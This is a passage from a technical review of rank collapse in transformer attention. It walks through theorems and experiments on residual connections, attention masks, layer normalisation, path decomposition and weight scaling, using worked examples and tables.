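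*Lambda-Skip Connections* (Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the theorem with an additional factor that depends on the attention weights, so the constant 4 is less reliable than the exponent. Lapenna and colleagues note that $\lVert\cdot\rVert_{1,\infty}$ isn't strictly a norm, because the size of a sum can exceed the sum of the sizes.

They proved a similar cubic bound in the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Their bound covers doubly stochastic attention, where both the rows and the columns of the attention matrix sum to one, and assumes that all scores are close to zero. They say the constant should be below one if the weights stay near their usual initial size. But a constant below one isn't enough for collapse, because here too the constant times the squared deviation has to be below one.

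Masumura and Taki also measured the rate directly. They built attention-only networks of one to twelve layers in the style of a small vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, and ran them on photographs with random initial weights. Relative to the size of the output, the deviation was 0.49 after one layer, 0.077 after two, 0.0008 after three and 0.000002 after four. The reduction per added layer grew from sixfold to about 95-fold to more than 400-fold, so the decay was faster than exponential. After the fourth layer, the deviation stopped falling, probably because rounding errors had become as large as the deviation.

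### Removing the residual connections

Dong and colleagues looked for the same effect in the language models BERT, XLNet and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer. They ran each model on 32 samples of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies and measured the relative token deviation after every layer, before and after training. Without residual connections, all three models collapsed rapidly.

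MLPs did not seem to help against collapse, although Dong and colleagues had expected them to. An MLP can stretch the difference between two tokens by up to a factor $\lambda$, its Lipschitz constant, which raises the constant in the bound to $4H\beta\lambda/\sqrt{d_{qk}}$. They concluded from this that MLPs counteract collapse, but a higher upper bound on the deviation doesn't make the deviation itself larger. An MLP also applies the same function to every token, so it can't separate tokens that are already identical.

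The experiment can't settle the matter either, because the MLPs were trained only on inputs that included the residual stream. Removing the residual connections from a trained model gives the MLPs very different vectors, a problem known as distribution shift. Dong and colleagues pointed this out and expected a retrained model to collapse more slowly. Lapenna and colleagues trained complete transformers to classify news articles, handwritten digits and photographs of cats and dogs, then switched off the residual connections in the same way. Token deviation fell from the first layer, but they too list the lack of retraining as a limitation.

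Masumura and Taki trained networks without residual connections from scratch on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They compared standard attention with their own design, Hopfield attention, which passes a running average of the attention scores from each layer to the next. The table lists the accuracy of these trained networks alongside the relative deviation in the untrained attention-only networks.

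| Layers | Standard: deviation | Standard: accuracy | Hopfield: deviation | Hopfield: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 55% | 0.88 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.077 | 64% | 0.83 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.000002 | 57% | 0.76 | 86% |
| 8 | 0.000002 | 49% | 0.59 | 80% |
| 12 | 0.000002 | 10% | 0.40 | 10% |

This partly fits the theory, since standard attention got worse beyond two layers and the design that kept tokens apart could use more depth. But the four-layer standard network still reached 57%, compared with a chance rate of 10%, even though its tokens would have been nearly identical at the start of training. Either training undid much of the collapse, or the network didn't need differences between patches. The second explanation is quite possible, since classifying a whole image requires differences between images.

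The twelve-layer failures are harder to attribute to collapse alone. Accuracy fell to chance in both designs, even though the untrained Hopfield network kept a relative deviation of 0.40 at that depth. Very deep networks without residual connections are also hard to train for other reasons, such as vanishing gradients, and accuracy alone can't separate these causes.

Dong and colleagues avoided the training problem in a smaller experiment. They trained a single layer to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle. During training, the layer always received the correct current positions, and it learned to predict the next ones almost perfectly even without a residual connection. They then repeatedly fed the layer its own predictions, which amounts to running a deep network with the same weights in every layer.

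With attention alone, the two points drifted together instead of following their arcs. Adding a residual connection or an MLP stopped or drastically slowed the drift. Widening the layer from 32 to 128 dimensions also slowed it until it was hardly visible, as the theorem would suggest, because wider layers usually start with a larger $\beta$. Nobody removed components after training, so the kind of distribution shift that affected BERT can't explain the result. However, the task has only two tokens in two dimensions, and errors can build up whenever a network runs on its own predictions.

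### Paths through the network

To explain why residual connections make such a difference, Dong and colleagues rewrote the output of an attention network as a sum over paths. A path picks one head in each layer. With $W_h = W_{V,h} W_{O,h}$ for the value and output matrices of head $h$,

$$X^{(L)} = \sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L} \big(A^{(L)}_{h_L} \cdots A^{(1)}_{h_1}\big)\; X^{(0)}\; \big(W^{(1)}_{h_1} \cdots W^{(L)}_{h_L}\big).$$

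The formula is exact if the network has no MLPs or normalisation. Without residual connections, every path multiplies the input by $L$ attention matrices, so it averages the tokens $L$ times.

A residual connection gives each path one more option, which is to skip the layer. The number of paths that pass through exactly $l$ heads is then

$$\binom{L}{l} H^l,$$

because there are $\binom{L}{l}$ ways to choose the layers that the path doesn't skip and $H$ heads to choose from in each. The base version of BERT has twelve layers of twelve heads. That makes 144 paths of length one, 9,504 of length two and about 8.9 trillion of length twelve. There is also a single path of length zero, which skips every layer and delivers the original input to the end unchanged.

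Long paths appear to lose the differences between tokens. Lapenna and colleagues sampled 100 random paths of each length from their trained models and multiplied the attention matrices along each path. The products came closer to rank one as the paths got longer. Short paths average the tokens fewer times, so they preserve more of the differences.

The sum of all paths may still lose its diversity, because the other paths could cancel the input's differences or add a shared vector so large that the differences hardly matter by comparison. Dong and colleagues claim only that, with residual connections, infinitely many weight settings avoid collapse. This is a very weak guarantee. If all value matrices are zero, attention adds nothing and the input passes through unchanged for any query and key weights, which already gives infinitely many settings. The claim doesn't establish whether trained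 weights avoid collapse. Arangath Joseph and colleagues later proved a lower bound that applies more generally if the residual connection is strong enough.

For a one-head network with residual connections, Dong and colleagues show that a layer takes $r$ to at most $c\,r^3 + r$. This limit is never below $r$, so it can't show that tokens converge, and because it is only an upper bound, it can't show that they stay apart either. The paper calls the resulting bound vacuously large.

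### Do models rely on short paths?

Nearly all paths are long. The average path passes through 11 of 12 layers in BERT and 95 of 96 in GPT-3, which has 96 heads per layer. If long paths carry little information, most of this capacity is wasted, as Dong and colleagues suspected of GPT-3. But the number of paths of a given length doesn't determine how much they contribute to the output.

So they tested paths of different lengths separately, on three tasks with a small transformer for each:

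- **Memorisation.** The model learned a random sequence of zeros and ones for each of 500 English sentences, with one digit per token.
- **Sorting.** Given eight letters, the model predicted each letter's place in alphabetical order.
- **Convex hull.** Given ten random points in the plane, the model predicted which of them lie on the outer boundary of the set.

All three models had six layers, with two heads per layer for memorisation and sorting and three for the convex hull. After normal training, Dong and colleagues drew random sets of paths of the same length, added up their outputs and measured the sum's accuracy. Paths of length one scored above 0.8 on memorisation, 0.6 on sorting and 0.65 on the convex hull. Accuracy fell as paths got longer, and long paths did little better than guessing. The path of length zero was also useless, probably because it carries no information from other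 tokens. Dong and colleagues concluded that a transformer relies almost exclusively on short paths and behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks.

The accuracies are consistent with the theory but don't fully support the conclusion. A path of length one differs from a shallow network because its attention weights come from the full model. A head in layer six, for example, computes its weights from vectors that five earlier layers have already mixed. The path averages the input only once, but which tokens it averages may depend on all five of those layers.

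Long paths might also help by correcting the errors of the short paths, even if the long paths' output looks like noise in isolation. Removing the long paths from the sum and measuring how much accuracy the model loses would test more directly whether it needs them.

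## Attention masks and layer normalisation

The 2021 theorem assumes that every token attends to every other token and that nothing rescales the vectors between layers. GPT-style language models break both assumptions, because a causal mask hides later tokens and every layer normalises its input. Wu and colleagues (2024) added these features one at a time, still without residual connections or MLPs. They found that masks slow collapse but do not stop it, while normalisation can stop it for some weights.

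### Which tokens can reach which

In the directed graph of a mask, a centre node is a token whose information can reach every other token, directly or through tokens in between. The radius $r$ is the smallest number of layers in which a centre node's information can reach every other token.

| Mask | Centre nodes | Radius for 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | all tokens | 1 |
| Causal | first token only | 1 |
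| Window: itself and both neighbours | all tokens | 64 |
| Window: itself and the previous token | first token only | 127 |

Wu and colleagues proved that a network without normalisation collapses under any mask with a centre node, as long as each token can attend to itself and the weights stay bounded. After $t$ layers,

$$\mu(X^{(t)}) \le C\,(1-\epsilon^r)^{t/r}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on the weight that any permitted pair of tokens receives in any layer. The bound holds because the centre node's vector reaches every token within $r$ layers, and each layer passes on at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of it. So at least a fraction $\epsilon^r$ of every token's vector comes from this shared source, and the tokens can differ only in the rest.

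The causal mask meets the condition because every token can attend to the first one. Ignoring the value matrices, suppose three tokens each attend equally to every token the mask allows. The first token receives only its own vector, while the third keeps receiving the first token's vector, both directly and through the second. The first token's share of the third token's vector is 33% after one layer, 61% after two, 94% after five and 99.8% after ten.

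The tokens therefore converge to the first token's vector, which contains nothing from the rest of the text. This loses more concept information than collapse under full attention, where the shared vector can still summarise the input. Many models begin every text with the same marker. In a pure attention network that did this, complete collapse would make the token vectors identical across inputs as well as within each one.

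Tokens still collapse under a causal mask, but more slowly than under full attention. With equal weights, full attention makes all tokens identical in one layer. Under a causal mask, the second token averages two vectors and the third averages three, so they still differ after one layer. In the long run, each later token's distance to the first token halves with each layer, so the doubly exponential rate of the 2021 theorem does not hold.

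The bound is much too loose to predict the speed of collapse. For 128 tokens under a causal mask, $\epsilon$ can't exceed 1/128, because the last token divides its attention among all 128. Even with equal weights, the theorem guarantees a halving only every 88 layers. If attention scores range from −5 to 5, $\epsilon$ can be as low as 0.0000004, and a guaranteed halving takes about two million layers.

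### Local and focused attention

A larger radius weakens the guarantee further. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the bound halves every 7 layers for a radius of one, every 138 for two and about every 2,080 for three. A weaker upper bound doesn't prove that collapse is slower, but the four-node path from graph averaging shows that a larger radius can slow it. Averaging on that path amounts to applying a window mask to four tokens. It takes many rounds to make the tokens alike, while equal attention to all four takes one.

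Wu and colleagues also tested the four masks in the table on BERT's attention layers alone, using 3,000 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia. Token deviation fell exponentially under every mask, but more slowly under more local masks.

Local masks also slow useful mixing. If each token sees only itself and the previous one, then after 12 layers the last of 128 tokens has received no information from the first 115. Wu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since a network can't compute every function of the whole sequence unless it has enough layers for information to cross the graph.

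Focused attention also makes $\epsilon$ smaller, which weakens the guarantee. When Wu and colleagues sharpened the softmax in trained attention layers, the early stage of collapse slowed, mainly in shallow layers and under full attention. The effect may be weaker in deep layers because tokens that are already alike have similar attention scores, which leaves a sharper softmax little difference to magnify.

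Focused attention helps only if different tokens attend to different targets. If they all copy the same token, they become alike immediately, however small $\epsilon$ is.

### Normalisation with orthogonal value matrices

Dong and colleagues argued in 2021 that layer normalisation plays no role in rank collapse. They treated it as a rescaling of the columns of $X$, which a value matrix can absorb. Wu and colleagues point out that normalisation instead rescales the rows, with a separate factor for each token, which no value matrix can do. The column version wouldn't support the claim about token deviation either, because token deviation would stay constant if every column had a standard deviation of one.

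Wu and colleagues model normalisation as scaling every token to length one, without subtracting the mean or applying learned scale factors. They first consider orthogonal value matrices, which preserve the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. They prove that tokens still collapse exponentially with these matrices if every token can reach every other and the starting vectors are linearly independent.

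For a causal mask, the proof instead requires that no two starting tokens have a negative cosine similarity. The tokens then all lie on the same side of the sphere, so averaging moves them towards each other. The rotation and rescaling don't change the angles between them. The embeddings of BERT and ALBERT met the cosine similarity condition in the three texts that Wu and colleagues checked.

### Two tokens that stay apart

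Other value matrices can prevent collapse, and two tokens in two dimensions are enough to show how. Wu and colleagues use a causal mask and set the query and key matrices to zero, so the second token always gives equal weight to both tokens. With their free parameter set to 2, the value matrix is

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It changes a vector $(a, b)$ to $(a, 2a+b)$. Let the first token be $(0,1)$, which this matrix leaves in place, and let the second start at $(-1,0)$. The first layer then does the following:

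1. The value matrix changes the second token to $(-1,-2)$.
2. Averaging this with $(0,1)$ gives $(-0.5,-0.5)$.
3. Scaling to length one gives $(-0.71,-0.71)$.

Further layers repeat these steps. The table follows the second token with and without step 3.

| Layer | With normalisation | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1.00, 0.00) | (−1.00, 0.00) |
| 1 | (−0.71, −0.71) | (−0.50, −0.50) |
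| 2 | (−0.53, −0.85) | (−0.25, −0.25) |
| 4 | (−0.50, −0.87) | (−0.06, 0.44) |
| 10 | (−0.50, −0.87) | (0.00, 0.98) |

Normalisation prevents the second token from merging with the first, and the second token settles 150 degrees away instead. At this resting point, the value matrix adds $2 \times (-0.5) = -1$ to the second coordinate, which cancels the 1 that comes from the first token. This leaves half the old vector, and normalisation restores its length. Without normalisation, the first coordinate halves in every layer, so the push away from the first token fades while the pull towards it stays the same.

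The second token reaches this resting point from any starting direction within a 150-degree arc. It merges with the first token from nearly all other directions, even with normalisation.

Using larger matrices of the same kind, Wu and colleagues constructed causal networks that have equilibria of every rank from one to full. They also proved that a random input has a positive probability of never converging to rank one. In simulations, however, few inputs converged to these equilibria. The construction also relies on earlier tokens not attending to later ones, and it is not known whether similar equilibria exist under full attention.

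The effect also occurs without special matrices. When Wu and colleagues added only normalisation to the attention layers of a randomly initialised BERT, token deviation stayed well above zero, even across 128 layers. In the trained model, normalisation kept token deviation stable only in combination with other components, although removing parts of a trained model creates a distribution shift.

### Exact rank and closeness

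Cirrincione (2026) takes a third position in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, arguing that normalisation neither causes nor prevents rank collapse because it leaves the affine rank of the tokens exactly unchanged. Affine rank is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the tokens, so it is zero if they share a single point, one if they span a line and two if they span a plane.

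The theorem isn't quite right. The tokens $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$ lie on a line, so their affine rank is one. Scaling them to length one gives $(1,0)$, $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(0.45,0.89)$, which lie on a circle, so their affine rank is two. A three-dimensional version of this example meets all four of the theorem's conditions. When the tokens are linearly independent, as 128 tokens of width 768 normally are, one of the conditions always fails, but the affine rank still stays the same.

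Layer normalisation usually preserves the ordinary rank of a matrix. Multiplying each row by a positive number can't change the rank, and subtracting the mean and applying the learned scales rarely does.

But exact rank is a poor measure of collapse. In the two-token example, the rank is two at every layer, with or without normalisation. After ten layers, however, the tokens' cosine similarity is above 0.99999 without normalisation and −0.87 with it. Cirrincione's claim about rank and Wu and colleagues' claim about collapse are both true of this example, but only the second concerns how close the tokens are.

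Causal attention can't lower the exact rank in any finite number of layers if the value matrices are invertible. The attention matrix is also invertible because it is triangular and has positive weights on its diagonal. The rank falls to one only in the limit, although the tokens become practically identical much earlier.

In practice, researchers measure rank by counting the singular values above some threshold. Cirrincione set the threshold at a thousandth of the largest singular value and found almost the same rank before and after normalisation in BERT, with an average difference of 0.04 at ranks near 64. The difference was just as small with half of the learned scale factors set to zero, which violates one of the theorem's conditions, so the test is not sensitive.

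Trained models also have token matrices with full rank even though the tokens are similar. Wu and colleagues measured BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT on Wikipedia excerpts. The token matrices kept full rank at every layer, and even the smallest singular value stayed clearly above zero. Yet the absolute cosine similarity between tokens tended to rise with depth, and one direction was usually much stronger than the rest.

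### Normalisation alongside a residual connection

Wu and colleagues' theorems leave out residual connections. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) includes them, but sets the query, key and value matrices to the identity and treats depth as continuous time $t$. In this model, tokens generally converge to a single direction wherever the normalisation is placed, but its position determines how fast they converge.

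If normalisation follows each addition, as in the original transformer, the gap between the tokens' cosine similarity and 1 shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ with depth $t$. Most recent models normalise before attention instead, which allows the residual stream to grow. As a vector gets longer, an update of the same size rotates it less, so the gap shrinks only like $1/t^2$. Between depths 10 and 20, it falls by a factor of four instead of almost 500 million. The mathematical model behind these rates probably exaggerates the slowdown, because its vectors grow in proportion to depth, while measurements at random initialisation show growth closer to the square root of depth.

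Identity value matrices are also a special case. In *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) conjectured that with more general value matrices, causal attention sorts the tokens into two clusters that point in opposite directions. In *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) proved this for symmetric value matrices with a positive largest eigenvalue, under further restrictions on the query and key weights. The tokens then form a rank-one matrix but are not all identical. The value matrix fixes the axis on which both clusters lie, so a token can then encode only which end of that axis it is on.

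That limit may also be far beyond the depth of real models. In one simulation, Nguyen and colleagues passed 64 tokens through 5,000 identical layers before reporting the two clusters. They think trained transformers are unlikely to meet their assumptions exactly.

All these theorems describe a single head without MLPs. A head in BERT can write to at most 64 of the model's 768 dimensions, so its combined value and output matrix can't be orthogonal or invertible. Only the sum over several heads could behave like the matrices in the proofs. MLPs can also move tokens in ways that attention can't, and Wu and colleagues expect that a network needs MLPs to reach arbitrary arrangements of tokens.

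## What residual connections change in theory

Most of the collapse theorems leave out residual connections, which carry the tokens' earlier differences forward. But when attention averages broadly, it adds nearly the same vector to every token, and over many layers this shared component can grow until the differences are small by comparison. Whether tokens become alike therefore depends on whether the shared component grows faster than the differences.

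### Growth factors when every layer is the same

Dovonon and colleagues calculated these growth rates for a simplified transformer. It has one attention head per layer, no MLPs and no normalisation, and every layer uses the same weights and the same attention matrix $A$. With $W = W_V W_O$, each layer computes

$$X_{\text{next}} = X + A X W.$$

Some token matrices keep their pattern under this operation and change only in size. Take a column $u$ with one number per token such that $Au = \lambda_A u$, and a direction $w$ such that $w^\top W = \lambda_H w^\top$. If every token's vector lies along $w$, in the amounts that $u$ lists, then $X = u w^\top$ and

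$$X_{\text{next}} = u w^\top + (Au)(w^\top W) = (1 + \lambda_H \lambda_A)\, u w^\top.$$

Unless the matrices are degenerate, any starting $X$ is a sum of such patterns. Each layer multiplies each pattern by that pattern's own factor, and the pattern whose factor has the largest absolute value eventually dominates.

Patterns in which all tokens are identical have an attention eigenvalue of exactly 1, because the weights in each row of $A$ sum to one. All other attention eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value if every weight is positive, as Dovonon and colleagues assume. A causal mask sets some weights to zero, but the conclusion still holds because the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries. Here these are 1 for the first token and, for each later token, the weight it puts on itself.

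For example, suppose two tokens each put a weight of 0.6 on themselves and 0.4 on the other, which gives attention eigenvalues of 1 and 0.2. The tokens hold the numbers 2 and 0, which split into a shared part of 1 and differences from it of 1 and −1.

| Layer type | Shared part, per layer | Difference, per layer | Tokens after 12 layers | Difference ÷ shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual, $\lambda_H = 0.5$ | × 0.5 | × 0.1 | 0.0002 and 0.0002 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
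| Residual, $\lambda_H = 0.5$ | × 1.5 | × 1.1 | 132.9 and 126.6 | 0.024 |
| Residual, $\lambda_H = -0.5$ | × 0.5 | × 0.9 | 0.283 and −0.282 | 1,157 |

Without a residual connection, the factor is $\lambda_H \lambda_A$, so the difference shrinks to a fifth per layer relative to the shared part, whatever $\lambda_H$ is, and collapse is certain. With a residual connection and $\lambda_H = 0.5$, the difference triples over 12 layers but the shared part grows 130-fold, so the tokens still become relatively more alike, though far more slowly than without the connection. With $\lambda_H = -0.5$, each layer subtracts half of the average from every token, which removes the shared part faster than the difference.

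A negative $\lambda_H$ doesn't guarantee that the differences will dominate. If it is below about −1.67 in this example, each layer reverses the shared part and increases its size relative to the difference. Dovonon and colleagues proved that, for any attention matrix of the assumed kind, the differences dominate if all eigenvalues of $W$ lie between −1 and 0 (excluding 0), and the shared part dominates if they are all positive.

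Even when the differences between tokens dominate, the tokens lose information. In the limit, they usually all lie along a single line, some pointing one way and some the other, much like the two clusters that Nguyen and colleagues found for causal attention. The rank stays above one only if several patterns share the largest factor. Dovonon and colleagues therefore regard rank collapse as likely but not inevitable, and identical tokens as only one possible outcome.

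Real token vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so $W$ has many eigenvalues, usually of both signs. If they include both 0.5 and −0.5, the four factors in the example are 1.5, 1.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the shared part dominates because it has the largest factor, 1.5. A random matrix has eigenvalues scattered roughly evenly around zero, so the shared part should also dominate in an untrained network of this kind. Avoiding collapse requires a matrix with few large positive eigenvalues, which is rare by chance but might result from training.

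### Trained vision models and a BERT variant

Dovonon and colleagues compared the theory with trained models, using mean cosine similarity, effective rank and the size of the token deviation divided by the size of the shared part. In four vision transformers trained on ImageNet, tokens generally grew more alike with depth. Effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models but kept falling in the deeper ones. A small vision transformer trained on CIFAR showed less smoothing at greater depth on all three measures. Crammed BERT, a version of BERT designed to be trained on one graphics card in a day, alternated between more and less smoothing.

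The measures also gave conflicting results within a single model. Dovonon and colleagues found that the attention layers in Crammed BERT raised the relative token deviation by 0.99, which indicates less smoothing. But these layers also raised cosine similarity by 0.26 and lowered effective rank by 5.9, both of which indicate more smoothing.

These measurements show that trained transformers need not oversmooth, but they don't show that the eigenvalues of $W$ are the reason. To test this more directly, Dovonon and colleagues trained models with these eigenvalues restricted to either between −1 and 0 or between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-100, the negative range reduced smoothing on all three measures and the positive range increased it, as the theory predicts. On ImageNet, the choice of range barely affected relative deviation or cosine similarity, but changed effective rank somewhat in later layers.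 In Crammed BERT, the negative range lowered only cosine similarity, and the positive range increased smoothing only as measured by relative deviation and effective rank.

Normalisation may be one reason for the mixed results. If a model normalises before attention, a negative learned scale factor flips the sign of the vectors that enter attention but not of those on the residual connection. This has the same effect as flipping the sign of $\lambda_H$, so a layer built to sharpen differences smooths them instead.

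Dovonon and colleagues left normalisation and MLPs out of the theory because, with them included, the eigenvalues of the whole system no longer follow from those of its parts. The same problem arises if layers have different weights, since a pattern that one layer only rescales will generally be changed in other ways by the next. The formula is therefore most useful for seeing what a residual connection makes possible, and it can't predict how similar the tokens will be at layer 20 of a particular model.

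### Random weights and the scale of each layer's output

Each layer of an untrained network has its own random weights, so one can't multiply eigenvalues from layer to layer. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues instead calculated averages over the random weights in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022). They assume that every token attends equally to all tokens, which is nearly true at the usual initialisation, and they leave out normalisation and the MLP's non-linear function. They multiply attention's output by $\alpha_1$, which is 1 in an ordinary transformer, before adding it to the layer's input.

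With equal attention weights, every token receives the same vector, so attention leaves the differences between tokens untouched. It changes only the average token. A random value matrix turns the average token into a vector of about the same length in an unrelated direction. Adding this vector at strength $\alpha_1$ raises the average token's squared length by a factor of $1 + \alpha_1^2$ on average. The simplified MLP enlarges the shared part and the differences equally. After $L$ layers, the ratio of the shared part to the differences, both in expected squared size, has therefore grown by

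$$(1 + \alpha_1^2)^L.$$

At ordinary strength the ratio doubles in every layer, so the correlation between tokens approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. Noci and colleagues proved that, under their theorem's assumptions, setting $\alpha_1 = 1/\sqrt{L}$ prevents this collapse, where $L$ is the total number of layers. The ratio then grows by a factor of $(1 + 1/L)^L$ across the whole network, which never exceeds $e \approx 2.72$. In the limit of infinitely many layers, the correlation stays below 1 unless the tokens were already aligned at the start.

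*Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) summarises the theory differently, stating that a scaling of $1/\sqrt{l}$ can delay collapse but not prevent it. That would be correct if $l$ were the number of the individual layer, so that layer 1 had strength 1, layer 4 had strength ½ and so on. The ratio would then grow by

$$\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{1}\Big)\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big) \cdots \Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{L}\Big) = L + 1,$$

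which has no upper limit. But Noci and colleagues' theorem gives every layer the same strength and sets it by the total depth. The table compares the three choices for a long text whose tokens start with a correlation of 0.10.

| Layers | Strength 1 | Strength $1/\sqrt{l}$, by layer number | Strength $1/\sqrt{L}$, by total depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 24 | 1.000 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
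| 100 | 1.000 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

The middle column also roughly describes models that normalise before attention, since their residual stream grows like the square root of depth. This should delay collapse without ruling it out. Noci and colleagues found in simulations that normalising before attention slowed the rise in correlation when they did not scale down the outputs.

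The analysis uses a linear version of the MLP, which leaves the correlation between token vectors unchanged, whereas ReLU makes them more similar on average. A real MLP would therefore speed up the collapse at strength 1, and the proof that scaling prevents collapse doesn't automatically extend to it.

Dovonon and colleagues suspect that Noci and colleagues' assumption of equal attention explains why the two theories disagree, but the random weights seem more important. With equal attention, $\lambda_A$ is zero for every pattern of differences, so each pattern has a growth factor of exactly 1. The differences would still dominate if the eigenvalues of $W$ were between −1 and 0, because the shared part would shrink. In Noci and colleagues' model, the shared part grows because new random directions rarely cancel what is already there.

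### Why collapse makes attention hard to train

Noci and colleagues also proved that complete collapse stops the query and key matrices from learning. If all tokens are identical, their value vectors are too, and any weighted average of them is that same vector. Changing the attention weights then doesn't change the output, so the gradients for the query and key matrices, which set those weights, are zero.

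Partial collapse also weakens the query gradients. If every pair of tokens has correlation $\rho$, the expected squared gradient of the attention output is proportional to $(1-\rho)^2$ for the queries and to $1 + (n-1)\rho$ for the values. Compared with uncorrelated tokens, a correlation of 0.9 among 128 tokens reduces the expected squared query gradient to 1% and multiplies the expected squared value gradient by about 115. Training can then change what attention copies much more easily than which tokens it copies from.

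Training can still make tokens less similar if the early layers have not collapsed. Noci and colleagues trained translation models of 6 to 24 layers and found that deeper ones started with more similar tokens and had more trouble reducing that similarity, unless the layers' outputs were scaled down. They also trained six-layer models with plain gradient descent and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. A standard model with normalisation scored 31.4. Removing normalisation and scaling down the outputs raised the score to 32.8, and also rescaling the attention scores to balance the query and value gradients raised it to 35.7. This roughly matched the 35.4 of a standard model trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Balancing the gradients therefore helped more than scaling the outputs, at least at this depth.

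### Rank collapse and entropy collapse

Large initial query and key weights would make attention less uniform, but Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) show in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* that such weights lead to a different failure. They treat the attention scores as random energies in a model from statistical physics and calculate what happens in very long texts. For a text of $T$ tokens, the scores have a standard deviation of $\beta\sqrt{\log T}$, where $\beta$ depends on the size of the query and key weights.

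The behaviour changes abruptly at a critical value, which for normalised tokens with average cosine similarity $\rho$ is

$$\beta_c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\rho}}.$$

When $\beta$ is below $\beta_c$, each token spreads its attention so widely that all tokens receive practically the same average, which leads to rank collapse unless something counteracts it. When $\beta$ is above $\beta_c$, each token puts most of its attention on a few others, and the sum of its squared attention weights approaches $1 - \beta_c/\beta$. With unrelated tokens and $\beta = 1.8$, this sum is 0.21, which corresponds to attending to about five tokens regardless of text length.

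Giorlandino and Goldt call this entropy collapse, after the low entropy of the attention weights. The tokens remain different, but the random initial weights determine which ones receive attention, and this is hard to change through training. A one-layer model that started with large query and key weights never learned properly, while one that started with small weights gradually developed more varied attention.

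They combined these results with formulas for residual connections, normalisation and MLPs to draw a diagram for a 60-layer BERT. One axis is $\beta$ and the other is $\alpha$, the strength of the residual connection around attention. (Here $\alpha$ multiplies the old vector, whereas Noci and colleagues' $\alpha_1$ multiplies the new one.) The diagram has three regions:

- If $\beta$ is above $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, entropy collapse prevents training at any $\alpha$.
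- If $\beta$ is below that and $\alpha$ is too small, rank collapse prevents training.
- If $\beta$ is small and $\alpha$ is large enough for the depth, the model trains.

They then trained models from each region on short children's stories. With the standard initialisation, where $\beta$ is about 0.02, the 60-layer model failed at $\alpha = 1$ but learned at 1.5 and 2. With $\beta = 1.8$, even a 12-layer model failed at all three values of $\alpha$. An ordinary residual connection is therefore not always enough, at least in a very deep model that normalises after each addition, as BERT does.

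For small $\beta$, their formula for attention agrees with Noci and colleagues' growth rule. The ratio of the shared part to the differences is multiplied by $1 + \sigma^2/\alpha^2$ at each layer, where $\sigma^2$ measures the size of the value weights and was 0.2 in these experiments. If the MLPs are left out, the ratio grows about 56,000-fold over 60 layers at $\alpha = 1$, about 170-fold at $\alpha = 1.5$ and about 19-fold at $\alpha = 2$. Over the 12 layers of BERT-base, it grows only about ninefold at $\alpha = 1$, which may be why nobody needed a stronger residual connection to train the original model.

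Giorlandino and Goldt also tested subtracting the average value vector from attention's output, which leaves the residual connection unchanged. In the eigenvalue formula, this changes the attention eigenvalue of the shared pattern from 1 to 0, so attention no longer amplifies the pattern. In preliminary experiments, 30-layer models with this change trained in settings where models with standard attention failed to train.

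The theory fits causal models less well. Early tokens can attend to only a few others, so they keep distinct representations, and rank collapse mainly affects the later tokens of a long text. Probes often read the last token, so distinct early tokens help them little. However, the theory concerns only how similar the late tokens of one text are to each other.

### The cost of protecting differences

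A network could best avoid collapse by adding almost nothing at each layer, but Everett (2026) argues in *Transforming Rank* that such a network would waste its depth. The paper analyzes stacks of MLP blocks without attention. It studies their input–output Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change to the input vector changes the final vector. If this matrix has a low effective rank, most small changes to the input hardly affect the output. The analysis is therefore relevant to the differences between inputs that a probe needs, but without attention it doesn't apply to similarity between tokens.

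Each MLP block reduces this rank, and the residual connection restores it by carrying the input around the block. When Everett placed residual connections around only every fourth block, the rank fell through the blocks and rose again at each connection.

Rank falls quickly with depth when a block's contribution is large relative to the vector that bypasses it. When the contribution is small, more rank survives, but nearly all of the signal takes short paths, as in Dong and colleagues' path decomposition, and the network resembles a collection of separate shallow networks. Later blocks then build little on what earlier blocks computed.

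The position of normalisation affects this balance. Normalising after each addition resets the length of the residual stream, so every block makes an equally large relative contribution and the rank keeps falling. With normalisation before each block instead, the rank levels off, but the stream keeps growing, so later blocks change it less and less. Everett trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10. Those that normalised before each block learned at every depth and weight scale tested, while the accuracy of the others fell towards chance where the effective rank at initialisation was only 1–2% of the width.

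Everett also found that the rank depends on a block's relative strength multiplied by $\sqrt{L}$. A strength of $1/\sqrt{L}$ therefore keeps the rank about the same at any depth. This matches Noci and colleagues' scaling, although the two analyses measure different things. Yet many frontier models leave their blocks at full strength. Everett takes this to hint that stronger contributions improve performance. The reason may also be that normalising before each block already protects enough against rank collapse.

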